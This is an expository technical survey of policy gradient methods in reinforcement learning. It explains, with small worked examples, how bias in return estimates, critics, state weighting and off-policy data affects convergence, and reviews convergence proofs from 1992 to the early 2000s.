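# Unbiased return estimates in policy gradient methods: when convergence depends on them, and when biased estimates end in a suboptimal policy

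## Policies, returns and what bias means

Policy gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment (a video game, a simulated robot, a conversation with a user) and receives numerical rewards. It follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written collectively as θ. A policy gradient method repeatedly estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected total reward, then moves the parameters in the direction of more reward.

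Policy gradient methods depend on an estimate of the return, which comes from a limited number of trials and so contains errors. Errors that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low average out over more trials, but a consistent error in one direction, called bias, remains. The usual convergence proofs for these methods assume unbiased estimates, though many algorithms used in practice have biased ones.

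### A problem with two steps

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a problem small enough to work by hand, such as the one in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020). It has two states and two actions in each, here called A and B, and "go" and "stop". A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The agent begins in A. If it stops there, the episode (one run from start to finish) ends with no reward. If it goes, it arrives in B, where going earns a reward of 1, stopping earns nothing, and either action ends the episode.

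The policy has one parameter per state. The agent goes with probability σ(θ_A) in A and σ(θ_B) in B, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose θ_A = 0 and θ_B = 1.386, so the agent goes with probability 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with a discount for delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. A value below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the episode never ends, and it favours reaching a goal quickly. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, at which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The problem with A and B uses γ = 0.9. An agent that goes twice gets its reward of 1 on the second step, so its return from A is 0.9.

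Returns vary between episodes because the policy, and often the environment, is random. Three quantities summarise them. The action value Q is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. The state value V is the expected return from a state before the policy chooses an action. The advantage is Q minus V, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

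| State and action | Probability | Q | V of the state | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, go | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 | +0.36 |
| A, stop | 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| B, go | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| B, stop | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Going in A leads to B, which is worth 0.8. Discounted by 0.9 for the one-step delay, going in A is worth 0.72. The agent's objective, J(θ), is the expected return from the start, 0.9 × σ(θ_A) × σ(θ_B), which is currently 0.36. An agent that always chose to go would get 0.9.

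### Climbing by estimate

The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Here the slope is 0.18 for θ_A and 0.072 for θ_B. Gradient ascent takes repeated steps uphill,

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ),

where the step size α sets how far each step goes. One step with α = 1 raises the expected return from 0.36 to about 0.398.

That calculation used the rules of the environment, which a real agent does not have. Stochastic gradient ascent replaces ∇J with an estimate from sampled episodes. The classic method multiplies the return that followed each action by that action's score, the gradient of the log-probability of the action. For this policy, the score of going is one minus the probability of going, so it is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. An episode with two goes, which happens 40% of the time, gives an estimate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for θ_A. For θ_B it gives 0.9 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.18,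 where the 0.9 is the discount for B coming one step after the start. Every other episode earns nothing and gives zero for both. No single episode gives the exact gradient, but the average over episodes does, with 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 for θ_A and 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072 for θ_B.

### Bias and variance

The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average and the quantity it estimates. Its variance is the average squared distance from its own average, a measure of scatter. An estimate can have low bias and high variance, or the reverse.

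The value of going in A is 0.72. One way to estimate it is to go and record the return, which is 0.9 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. No single return equals 0.72, but the average does, so this estimate has zero bias. Its root-mean-square error is 0.36. Another way is to use a critic, a learned approximation of the value function. If the critic always outputs 0.42, its estimate has zero variance but is always 0.3 too low.

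With a single episode, the critic is more accurate on average. Its expected squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, is 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the observed return. Averaging the returns of two episodes lowers their expected squared error to 0.065, below the critic's. After a hundred episodes, the average return has a typical error of 0.036, while the critic is still off by 0.3.

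Practitioners tolerate biased estimates because unbiased ones can require extra episodes, which take time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the estimates in REINFORCE, the original algorithm built on observed returns, as unbiased but so noisy that a policy may need a large number of episodes to get near the optimum. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, accept some bias in exchange for lower variance, but they call bias the "more pernicious" of the two. Higher variance means an algorithm needs more samples, but bias can leave it with a poor solution however many samples it has.

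The arithmetic of a single step shows why variance is the more forgiving problem. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, quote the standard bound on the expected gain from one step. For an unbiased gradient estimate g it reads

E[J(new θ)] − J(old θ) ≥ (α − Lα²/2)‖∇J‖² − (Lα²/2)Var(g),

where L limits how fast the slope of J can change. The gain shrinks in proportion to α as the steps get smaller, but the penalty for variance shrinks with α², so a small enough step comes out ahead on average wherever the gradient is not zero and the variance is finite. Smaller steps do nothing about an estimate that points the wrong way.

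A biased return estimate can also give the estimated slope the wrong sign. If stopping in A instead pays 0.65 at once, going is still better, at 0.72, and the true slope for θ_A is +0.0175. But if the critic again estimates the value of going 0.3 too low, at 0.42, while the 0.65 for stopping is correct, the estimated slope is −0.0575 and each update makes going less likely. Even if the agent learned always to go in B, the true value of going in A would rise to 0.9 but the critic's estimate would rise only to 0.6, still below 0.65. The agent therefore ends up always stopping in A and receiving 0.65, when it could have received 0.9.

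If the critic had undervalued both actions in A by 0.3, the gap between them would still have been 0.07, and the average update for θ_A would have been exactly right. A biased value estimate therefore does not always bias the gradient estimate, so "biased" is too vague unless it is clear whether it describes the return, the advantage or the gradient.

### Where bias enters

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, express the gradient in a form that makes the possible sources of error visible. Their policy gradient theorem is

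∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and d(s) is a weight for each state. An algorithm has to find a stand-in for Q, has to weight the states correctly, and has to draw its data from the current policy or correct for having drawn it from another. Bias can enter at any of these places.

The return estimate is the quantity used in place of Q. Observed returns are unbiased. A common alternative is bootstrapping, which keeps the first reward or first few rewards of an episode and replaces the rest with the critic's prediction. Bootstrapping could have produced the error of 0.3. If the critic puts the value of B at 0.467 when it is really 0.8, the estimate for going in A is 0.9 × 0.467 = 0.42 instead of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Schulman and colleagues point out that bootstrapping after a single step gives an unbiased advantage estimate if the critic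 has the true value function, but otherwise generally biases the gradient.

The states can be weighted wrongly even when every return estimate is right. In the theorem, d(s) adds up the probabilities of being in state s at each step, discounted by γ for every step since the start. State A has weight 1. The agent reaches B half the time, one step after the start, so B has weight 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Many programs leave out this discount, which raises B's weight to 0.5 and the slope for θ_B from 0.072 to 0.08. In this problem both slopes still point toward a higher return, but Nota and Thomas construct problems in which the same omission leads to the worst possible policy.

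Learning is on-policy when the data come from the current policy and off-policy when they come from a different one, such as an earlier version of the same agent. Off-policy data need reweighting. Suppose the episodes came from an older policy that went from A only a quarter of the time and played B as the current one does. A plain average would give 0.09 for the slope of θ_A, half the correct value. Multiplying by the importance ratio corrects this. The ratio is the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. For going in A it is 0.5/0.25 = 2, which restores the estimate to 0.18. Ratios become very large for actions the older policy hardly ever took, so programmers often cap them, which brings bias back. A cap of 1.5 would give 0.135 here.

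Old data also distort the weighting of states. The older policy reached B in 25% of episodes, while the current one would reach it in 50%. The two policies agree in B, so the ratio for the action there is 1 and doesn't correct this difference. The slope for θ_B is then 0.036, half of what it should be, unless the correction also includes the ratio for the earlier choice in A. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) notes that comparing two policies exactly is difficult for a related reason, because the formula uses states that the new policy visits, and these aren't available before it is deployed.

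An unbiased gradient requires more than an unbiased return. An algorithm can use complete, observed returns and still update the policy in the wrong direction because of how it weights states or reuses old data.

### Four things called convergence

When an author writes that a policy gradient method converges, the claim may be that the parameters settle, that the gradient tends to zero, that the policy becomes deterministic, or that it becomes optimal. These outcomes can come apart, and the problem with A and B is enough to show it. (Stopping in A pays nothing again.)

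The parameters settle if θ approaches a finite value. In this problem, exact gradient ascent succeeds even though the parameters never settle. Both slopes are positive at every finite θ, so θ_A and θ_B grow without bound while the policy gets closer to always going. Softmax policies extend σ to any number of actions. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) describes the same situation for these policies, where reaching the optimal deterministic policy requires sending parameters to infinity.

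The standard proofs show that the gradient tends to zero. A parameter value where the gradient is zero is a stationary point, where no small change in any direction yields a first-order improvement. Agarwal and colleagues call it the "folklore guarantee" that policy gradient methods reach such a point, given a smooth objective and either exact gradients or unbiased estimates with well-behaved variance. Papers sometimes describe this result in stronger terms. Sutton and colleagues claim convergence to a "locally optimal policy", meaning one that no nearby policy beats, but their theorem shows that the gradient goes to zero. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) also states its convergence rates in terms of the size of the gradient, because J is generally not concave and gradient ascent can stop at a point other than the global maximum.

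A small gradient is weak evidence of a good policy. If the agent goes with probability 0.99 in both states, its expected return is 0.88 and the length of the gradient is about 0.012. If it goes with probability 0.01 in A and 0.99 in B, the expected return is 0.009, close to the worst possible, yet the length of the gradient is even smaller, about 0.009. However, Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, identify conditions under which there are no suboptimal stationary points, and several classic control problems meet these conditions.

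A policy becomes deterministic when the probability of one action in each state tends to 1. That action may not be a good one. Chung and colleagues prove that in a choice between two options, a method with unbiased gradient estimates can have a positive probability of picking the worse option forever, as its parameter tends to minus infinity. When the agent cannot see the whole state, the best policy often involves chance, as with bluffing at cards. Still, *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) describes training with randomness and then deploying a deterministic policy as the more common scenario.

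People usually want an optimal policy, one whose expected return equals the best available. "Available" can mean achievable by the policies the parameters can express or by any policy at all, and the two may differ when the policy class is restricted. The agent with the faulty critic, which learned to take 0.65 and never go, is suboptimal in both senses. But as its behaviour in A becomes deterministic, the true gradient tends to zero, so a researcher who checked only those two things would report that it had converged.

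When does a policy gradient method need unbiased return estimates to converge, and in which of these senses? If the estimates are biased, does the method still find the best policy, stop within a bounded distance of it, or end with a bad one?

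## 1992 to 2000: deriving the gradient, and where the unbiased return enters

Changing θ changes how often each episode occurs, but not the reward of any particular episode. An agent that doesn't know the rules of its environment can't calculate those frequencies. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of algorithms on an identity that rewrites the gradient of the expected return as an average, which the agent can estimate from sampled episodes instead.

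### From an identity to REINFORCE

Write τ for an episode, P(τ) for its probability under the current policy and R(τ) for its return. The objective is J = Σ P(τ)R(τ), summed over all possible episodes. Only P depends on θ, so

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ).

This sum is not yet an average, because the quantities ∇P(τ) are not probabilities. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P/P, which means that ∇P = P∇log P. Substituting gives

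∇J = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) R(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)].

The agent can now run an episode, multiply its return by ∇log P(τ), and have an estimate that is correct on average.

It still seems to need the rules of the environment to work out P(τ), which is a long product: the probability of the starting state, then, for every step, the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the only terms in the sum that depend on θ are the log-probabilities of the actions. Everything else has a gradient of zero. What remains is

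∇log P(τ) = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ),

the sum of the scores of the actions taken, which the agent can calculate from its own policy.

Williams treated mainly tasks in which a reward follows each action at once. The update there is

Δθ = α(r − b)∇log π(a|s),

where r is the reward and b is a baseline, a number that does not depend on the chosen action. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the terms of this formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is α, the offset reinforcement is r − b, and the characteristic eligibility is the score. Williams proved that the average of this update equals α times the gradient of the expected reward.

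A second theorem covers episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end. The update multiplies that reward by the sum of all the scores, and the average update is again α times the gradient. Williams found this version especially slow in simulations because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the agent did. When rewards arrive during the episode, an action cannot affect earlier rewards, so Williams suggested crediting it only with later ones. OpenAI's student notes, *Extra Material*, include a proof that the earlier rewards contribute zero to the average update, so dropping them introduces no bias.

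### Baselines, and an update worked by hand

Baselines are harmless because probabilities sum to 1. Whatever θ is, the probabilities of the actions in a state add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The average score in any state is therefore

Σₐ π(a|s)∇log π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting b from the return subtracts b times the score from the update. If b does not depend on the action, it can be taken outside the average over actions, where it multiplies the average score, which is zero. Schulman and colleagues prove this for any b that depends only on the current state and what happened before the action. Rewards collected before the action meet that condition, so they drop out too.

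A single choice between two actions is enough to check the result by hand. Suppose left pays 1, right pays 0.5, and the agent goes left with probability p = σ(θ) = 0.2. The score is 1 − p = 0.8 for left and −p = −0.2 for right. The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5p, and the slope of σ is p(1 − p), so the true gradient is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. With α = 1, the updates for three different baselines are:

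| Baseline | Update after left (20%) | Update after right (80%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.130 |
| 0.6 | +0.32 | +0.02 | 0.08 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The algebra is the same for any two rewards. The average update is

p(r_left − b)(1 − p) − (1 − p)(r_right − b)p = p(1 − p)(r_left − r_right),

and b has cancelled.

With no baseline, every choice of right makes right more likely, even though it is the worse action. The average update is still correct because each of the rarer choices of left produces an update eight times as large. Williams observed that any baseline between the two rewards makes every update favour left. (Later work examined whether a baseline can also change where learning ends.) The mean reward, here 0.6, is a common baseline, but it does not minimise the variance. A baseline of 0.9 removes the variance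 entirely in this problem, though some would usually remain with random rewards or more actions. Williams reported that Peter Dayan's 1990 simulations suggested the minimum-variance baseline gave only slightly faster learning than the mean reward.

The baseline b must not depend on the action. For example, if b were 1 after left and 0.5 after right, every update would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

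### The policy gradient theorem

REINFORCE uses the return of a complete episode. To see whether anything else could stand in for that return, it helps to have a formula in which the action value appears explicitly, as it does in the policy gradient theorem of Sutton and colleagues:

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a).

The policy affects J by setting the probability of each action in each state and by determining how often the agent reaches each state. The formula has no derivative of d(s), even though d(s) changes with the policy. This is convenient because that derivative would depend on the rules of the environment.

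The proof starts from the value of a state, which is the average of its action values, V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s,a). By the product rule,

∇V(s) = Σₐ [∇π(a|s)Q(s,a) + π(a|s)∇Q(s,a)].

An action value consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′).

The reward r(s,a) and the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) belong to the environment and don't depend on θ. The only part of Q that changes with the policy is V(s′), so

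∇Q(s,a) = γ Σ P(s′|s,a)∇V(s′).

Putting this back into the first equation gives

∇V(s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s)Q(s,a) + γ × (the average of ∇V over the next state).

The first part, which we call the local term of s, measures what the agent gains by changing its action probabilities in s alone and leaving its later behaviour as it is. The same equation holds at the next state, so ∇V there is that state's local term plus γ times the average ∇V one step later. Repeating the substitution leaves only local terms, each multiplied by γ for every step since the start and by the probability of being in that state at that time. For each state s, these weights add up to d(s). Since J is the value of the starting state, this completes the proof.

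Q still includes the effect on the state distribution. In the problem with A and B, the agent's only reward comes from going in B, so J is also equal to d(B) × 0.8, with d(B) = 0.9σ(θ_A). Changing θ_A affects J only by changing how often the agent reaches B. Differentiating d(B) directly gives a slope of 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.18. Under the theorem, we multiply the change in the probability of going in A, 0.25, by the value of going there, 0.72. This also gives 0.18, because the 0.72 already includes the reward the agent expects in B.

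A different proof makes the cancellation visible. Papini (2026), in *Discounted Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic*, starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

J(θ) − J(θ′) = Σₛ d_θ(s) Σₐ π_θ(a|s) A_θ′(s,a).

Here A_θ′ is the advantage under the old policy, and the states and actions come from the new one. Differentiating with respect to θ produces a term with the derivative of d. When the two policies coincide, this term vanishes because the derivative is multiplied by the policy's average advantage over itself, which is zero in every state.

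Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998), in *Simulation-Based Optimization of Markov Reward Processes*, had already used a related formula for agents that run forever and maximise their average reward per step. They too pointed out that the gradient is much easier to estimate by simulation because the formula contains no derivative of the state probabilities. Sutton and colleagues extended the result to the discounted return from a starting state and gave a shorter proof.

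### The step that uses an unbiased return

The theorem contains sums over all states and actions, which an agent can estimate by sampling. Writing ∇π as π∇log π turns the sum over actions into an average over the actions the policy takes. The agent can estimate the sum over states by running the policy and weighting step t by γᵗ. It doesn't know Q(s,a), so Sutton and colleagues replace Q(s,a) with the return observed after the action, which gives REINFORCE again.

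This replacement is the step that relies on an unbiased return. Let Ĝ be any estimate of the return after action a in state s. Averaging first over everything that happens after the action, and then over states and actions, gives

E[∇log π(a|s) Ĝ] = E[∇log π(a|s) E[Ĝ | s,a]] = E[∇log π(a|s) Q(s,a)].

The first equality holds for every estimate, because the state and action determine the score. The second holds if Ĝ is unbiased given the state and action, meaning that its average over everything that could follow is Q(s,a). Any unbiased estimate gives the same average, whatever its variance and however the agent obtained it.

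Papini's notes contain an estimate that has the same average as the ordinary discounted return. After the action, the agent continues to each further step only with probability γ, and it adds up the rewards without discounting them. If it goes in A, it reaches B with probability 0.9 and then earns 1 with probability 0.8, so the estimate is 1 with probability 0.72 and 0 otherwise. Both estimates therefore average 0.72 and give the same expected update, but the variance is 0.20 for the randomly stopped sum and 0.13 for the ordinary return.

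An estimate can also be right on average in a state and still give the wrong slope. Suppose the agent's estimates in A are 0.3 too low for going and 0.3 too high for stopping. It takes each action half the time, so the errors cancel and the average estimate is 0.36, the true value of the state. But the estimated gap between the actions is 0.12 instead of 0.72, so the slope for θ_A falls from 0.18 to 0.03. For the slope to be right, the estimate has to be unbiased for each action separately, or the errors have to cancel in some other way.

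### A wrong critic and an exact gradient

Sutton and colleagues found a way to make them cancel. If a critic f(s,a) replaces Q in the theorem, the error in the gradient is

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s)∇log π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − f(s,a)].

The gradient is exact whenever this sum is zero. The critic's error is then orthogonal to the score, meaning that their product averages to zero over the states and actions of the current policy. By the baseline argument, an error that is the same for every action in a state always satisfies this condition, which is why a critic that undervalued both actions in A by 0.3 did no harm. The compatible function approximation theorem shows how to construct critics whose other errors also cancel.

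The recipe has two conditions. The critic must be compatible with the policy, which means that its gradient with respect to its own weights w equals the policy's score. A critic of the form f(s,a) = w·∇log π(a|s) satisfies this, and Sutton and colleagues report a remark by John Tsitsiklis that a form linear in the score may be the only one that does. The weights must also be the best fit to Q by least squares, counting each state and action as often as the current policy meets it. At the best fit, the derivative of the squared error is zero:

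E[(Q(s,a) − f(s,a))∇_w f(s,a)] = 0.

Compatibility allows ∇log π to replace ∇_w f in this equation, and the result is exactly the orthogonality condition.

To see how wrong such a critic can be, give the agent in the problem with A and B just one parameter, so that it goes with the same probability in both states, and set that probability to 0.5. Going in B is then worth 1, and going in A is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The score is 0.5 for going and −0.5 for stopping in either state. A compatible critic has a single weight and must give going the same advantage in A as in B, although the true advantages differ. The best fit is w = 0.62:

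| State | True advantage of going | Critic's estimate | Error | Weight d(s) | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.225 | 0.310 | +0.085 | 1 | +0.085 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.310 | −0.190 | 0.45 | −0.085 |

The critic is wrong in both states. Under its values, A contributes 0.155 to the slope and B contributes 0.070, while the true contribution of each is 0.1125. The policy has only one parameter, so the update depends only on the total, which is 0.225 in both cases. With a separate parameter for each state, the same critic would give two wrong slopes. It would also no longer be compatible, because a compatible critic would then have two weights and could represent both advantages exactly.

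Konda and Tsitsiklis independently reached the same conclusion in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* and gave it a geometric interpretation. Q can be viewed as a list with one entry for every state and action. The gradient depends on this list only through its weighted products with the scores, one for each policy parameter. A critic therefore needs to learn only the projection of Q onto the space that the scores span, which is the part of Q that some combination of scores can reproduce. This is much less to learn than the whole of Q when the policy has far fewer parameters than the environment has states. Konda and Tsitsiklis also allow the critic features beyond the scores, which can make its fitting more stable.

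An unbiased return is thus sufficient for an unbiased gradient but not necessary. In practice, the theorem partly shifts the need for unbiased returns to training the critic, which Sutton and colleagues suggest fitting to an unbiased estimate of Q, such as the observed return. The critic must also be refitted whenever the policy changes, because the scores and the weighting of states change too. Papini notes that practitioners usually prefer more flexible critics, such as neural networks, and accept that these may bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues' reservation is that the theory doesn't explain how to use the order of events to improve advantage estimates.

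Up to a constant factor, the fitted weights equal the natural policy gradient, a version of the gradient rescaled so that steps are measured by the change in the policy rather than in its parameters θ. An agent that has fitted a compatible critic can therefore add the critic's weights directly to θ.

### What the convergence proofs covered

None of this shows where a long series of updates ends up. Williams had no general convergence theory for REINFORCE and relied on simulations. Williams wrote that "there need be no such convergence" to a local maximum, even though one might expect it of such an algorithm.

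The standard result comes from the general theory of gradient methods. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*, consider updates of the form

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ(∇J(θₜ) + εₜ),

where εₜ is the error in the estimated gradient. (They minimise a cost, but the argument for maximising a return is the same.) Their theorem has four conditions:

- J is smooth: its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.
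- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both requirements.
- The error averages zero, given everything that has happened so far.
- The expected squared error is at most C(1 + ‖∇J‖²) for some constant C.

If J is bounded above, as it is when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, then J(θₜ) converges and the gradient tends to zero with probability 1.

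Each condition has a job in the proof. Smoothness implies that one update changes the objective by at least

αₜ‖∇J‖² + αₜ∇J·εₜ − (L/2)αₜ²‖∇J + εₜ‖².

The first term is the increase in J from moving along the gradient. The second averages zero because the gradient estimate is unbiased. The third is the loss from overshooting, and its total is finite because the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Since J can't rise without limit, the gains must also have a finite total. But the step sizes add up to infinity, so the gradient can't stay above any fixed positive size. It can't keep returning to that size either, because late in training every such return would raise J by at least a fixed amount. If the step sizes had a finite sum, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … do, the policy could settle at a point where the gradient isn't zero.

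A persistent bias would add to the second term, and this addition shrinks only as fast as the gain. The gain may still be larger far from a stationary point, but near such a point it is tiny and the bias can outweigh it.

The full theorem still allows some bias. The average update doesn't have to equal the gradient if it has a large enough component in the uphill direction and isn't too long. For example, an estimate that always averages half the true gradient is biased but satisfies the theorem. So does REINFORCE with a different fixed positive step size for each parameter, for which Williams had shown that the average update still points uphill. In both cases, the error shrinks along with the gradient, so it cannot outweigh the gradient near a stationary point.

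Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also removed the assumption, needed by many earlier proofs, that the parameters stay within some bounded region. Policy gradient methods often violate it. In the problem with A and B, for example, θ_A and θ_B grow without bound. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Nota and Thomas therefore state that the gradient tends to zero and that every *finite* point the parameters keep returning to is stationary. The problem with A and B has no such point, but the gradient still goes to zero.

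Marbach and Tsitsiklis proved convergence for an algorithm that learns from one continuous run, and their estimates were not even unbiased. Their agent subtracts a running estimate of the average reward at every step until it next visits a chosen state. This looks like a baseline, but the number of steps until that visit depends on the agent's actions, so the amount subtracted does too. If the running estimate is λ̃ and the true average is λ, the average update is

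E[T]∇λ + G(λ − λ̃),

where T is the time between visits and G depends on the policy. The second term is a bias, and it persists as long as λ̃ lags behind the changing policy. They proved that the lag disappears in the end and that the gradient tends to zero with probability 1, assuming among other things that every possible transition keeps at least some minimum probability. Convergence to a stationary point therefore did not require unbiased estimates at every step even in 1998.

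Theorem 3 of Sutton and colleagues proves convergence for a more idealised procedure. In each round, a compatible critic is fitted perfectly to the current policy, and the update then sums over every state and action with the correct weights. The update has no sampling noise, so the step sizes need only shrink to zero while adding up to infinity. The theorem does not apply to a critic that is still learning from samples while the policy changes, a case that Konda and Tsitsiklis began to address.

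The "locally optimal policy" of Theorem 3 is, strictly speaking, only a stationary point, and it can even be the worst policy available. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice and earns 1 if the two choices match. Its one parameter is p, the probability of going left each time, so its expected reward is p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.5 the slope is zero and the expected reward is 0.5, the lowest for any p. Always choosing the same side would earn 1. If the agent starts at p = 0.5 and follows the procedure in Theorem 3, p never changes, and the theorem's conclusion holds from the first step.

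## 1999 to 2003: the first proofs that tolerate error

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions that are worth 1.0 and 0.8 on average. It takes the first with probability p = σ(θ). If its estimates of the two values are q₁ and q₂, the expected update to θ is

αp(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂).

With correct estimates the difference is 0.2, so p rises towards 1 and the expected return approaches 1.0. Errors in the estimates may or may not change this outcome:

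| Error | Estimates | Largest error | Difference | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Add 0.5 to both | 1.5 and 1.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Double both | 2.0 and 1.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1.0, at twice the speed |
| Subtract 0.3 from the first | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Only the smallest of the three errors does lasting damage, because it alone makes the worse action look better. The size of an error matters less than its effect on the comparison between actions. If the first estimate is only 0.1 too low, the agent learns at half speed but still ends at 1.0, whereas it ends at 0.8 if the estimate is more than 0.2 too low.

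A critic can fit the true values closely and still rank states incorrectly. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011), which first appeared in 2001, gives an example with two states. State 1 gives no reward, and state 2 gives a reward of 1 on every visit. One action leads to state 2 two-thirds of the time, and the other does so one-third of the time. With a discount factor of 0.6, the values of states 1 and 2 under the best policy are 1 and 2. The critic has a single weight w, and its estimates for the two states are always 2w and w. The least-squares fit is w = 1, which gives estimates of 2 and 1 and so ranks the states in the wrong order. Setting w = −1 would rank them correctly, although the mean squared error would be nine times as large.

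Rewards are never negative, so the best-fitting w is positive under every policy, and the critic always gives state 1 the higher value. An agent that learned its policy from this critic would end up earning 1/3 per step from any starting point, when it could earn 2/3.

### Errors that shrink with the step size

The convergence theorem for unbiased estimates lets random errors keep their size as long as they average zero. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved a companion theorem for errors that do not average zero. They split each update into a useful direction sₜ and an error wₜ:

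θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ(sₜ + wₜ).

The requirements on J and the step sizes are the same as before. Written for maximising J, the other conditions are:

- sₜ is an ascent direction: ∇J·sₜ ≥ c₁‖∇J‖² and ‖sₜ‖ ≤ c₂(1 + ‖∇J‖), for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.
- The error shrinks at least as fast as the step size: ‖wₜ‖ ≤ αₜ(a + b‖∇J‖), for some positive constants a and b.

The conclusion is also the same: if J is bounded above, it converges and the gradient tends to zero.

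The harmless errors in the two-action problem satisfy the first condition. For example, doubling both estimates gives sₜ = 2∇J, which is an ascent direction. But subtracting 0.3 from the first estimate gives an average update of −½∇J, which is a descent direction.

The second condition works because the update multiplies the error by the step size. An error no larger than αₜ moves the parameters by at most αₜ², and the squared step sizes have a finite sum. If αₜ = 1/t, errors of size 1/t can move the parameters by a total of only 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. A constant error of 0.01 looks smaller at first, but it can move them by 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. Late in training, each update therefore satisfies

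J(θₜ₊₁) ≥ J(θₜ) + k₁αₜ‖∇J‖² − k₂αₜ²

for some positive constants k₁ and k₂. The total loss from the last term is finite, and the rest of the proof resembles the one for unbiased estimates.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had in mind neural network training, which often updates the parameters after each example instead of after a full pass through the data. By the second example, the parameters have moved by a distance proportional to the step size, so the second gradient is off by a similar amount. This error shrinks with the step size, but the bias in a return estimate usually doesn't. For example, a critic with too few features stays wrong however small the steps become, so a policy gradient method needs some other way to reduce its bias.

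### A discount that controls the bias

*Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025), which first appeared in 2000, introduced GPOMDP, an algorithm with an adjustable bias. It is named after the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not reveal it. The agent runs forever and maximises its average reward per step, so J here is that average.

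Earlier algorithms for such agents, including that of Marbach and Tsitsiklis, relied on recognising a chosen state each time the agent returned to it. Visits to that state may be rare, which raises the variance, and an agent that can't see the state may not know when it has returned. In their longer paper, Baxter and Bartlett judged it "difficult (if not impossible)" to get unbiased estimates from simulation without such a state.

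GPOMDP keeps a trace z, which is a fading sum of past scores. After each action and the reward r that follows, it makes two updates:

z ← βz + ∇log π(a|o)

Δ ← Δ + (rz − Δ)/t

Here o is the observation, t counts the steps so far, and Δ is the running average of rz, which serves as the gradient estimate. Each reward gives full credit to the latest action and a share βᵏ to the action k steps before it. The discount β (0 ≤ β < 1) appears only in the estimate, since the objective weights all rewards equally. The algorithm stores only two numbers for each policy parameter.

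For a fixed policy, Δ converges with probability 1. Its limit is a biased gradient, which we call g_β. This theorem is about the estimate, so it doesn't show where a long series of policy updates would end. The bias comes from a missing term in an exact formula:

∇J = βg_β + (1 − β) Σₛ ∇d(s)V_β(s).

Here d(s) is the long-run share of time in state s, and V_β(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s. GPOMDP leaves out the second term, which contains the policy's effect on how often the agent visits each state.

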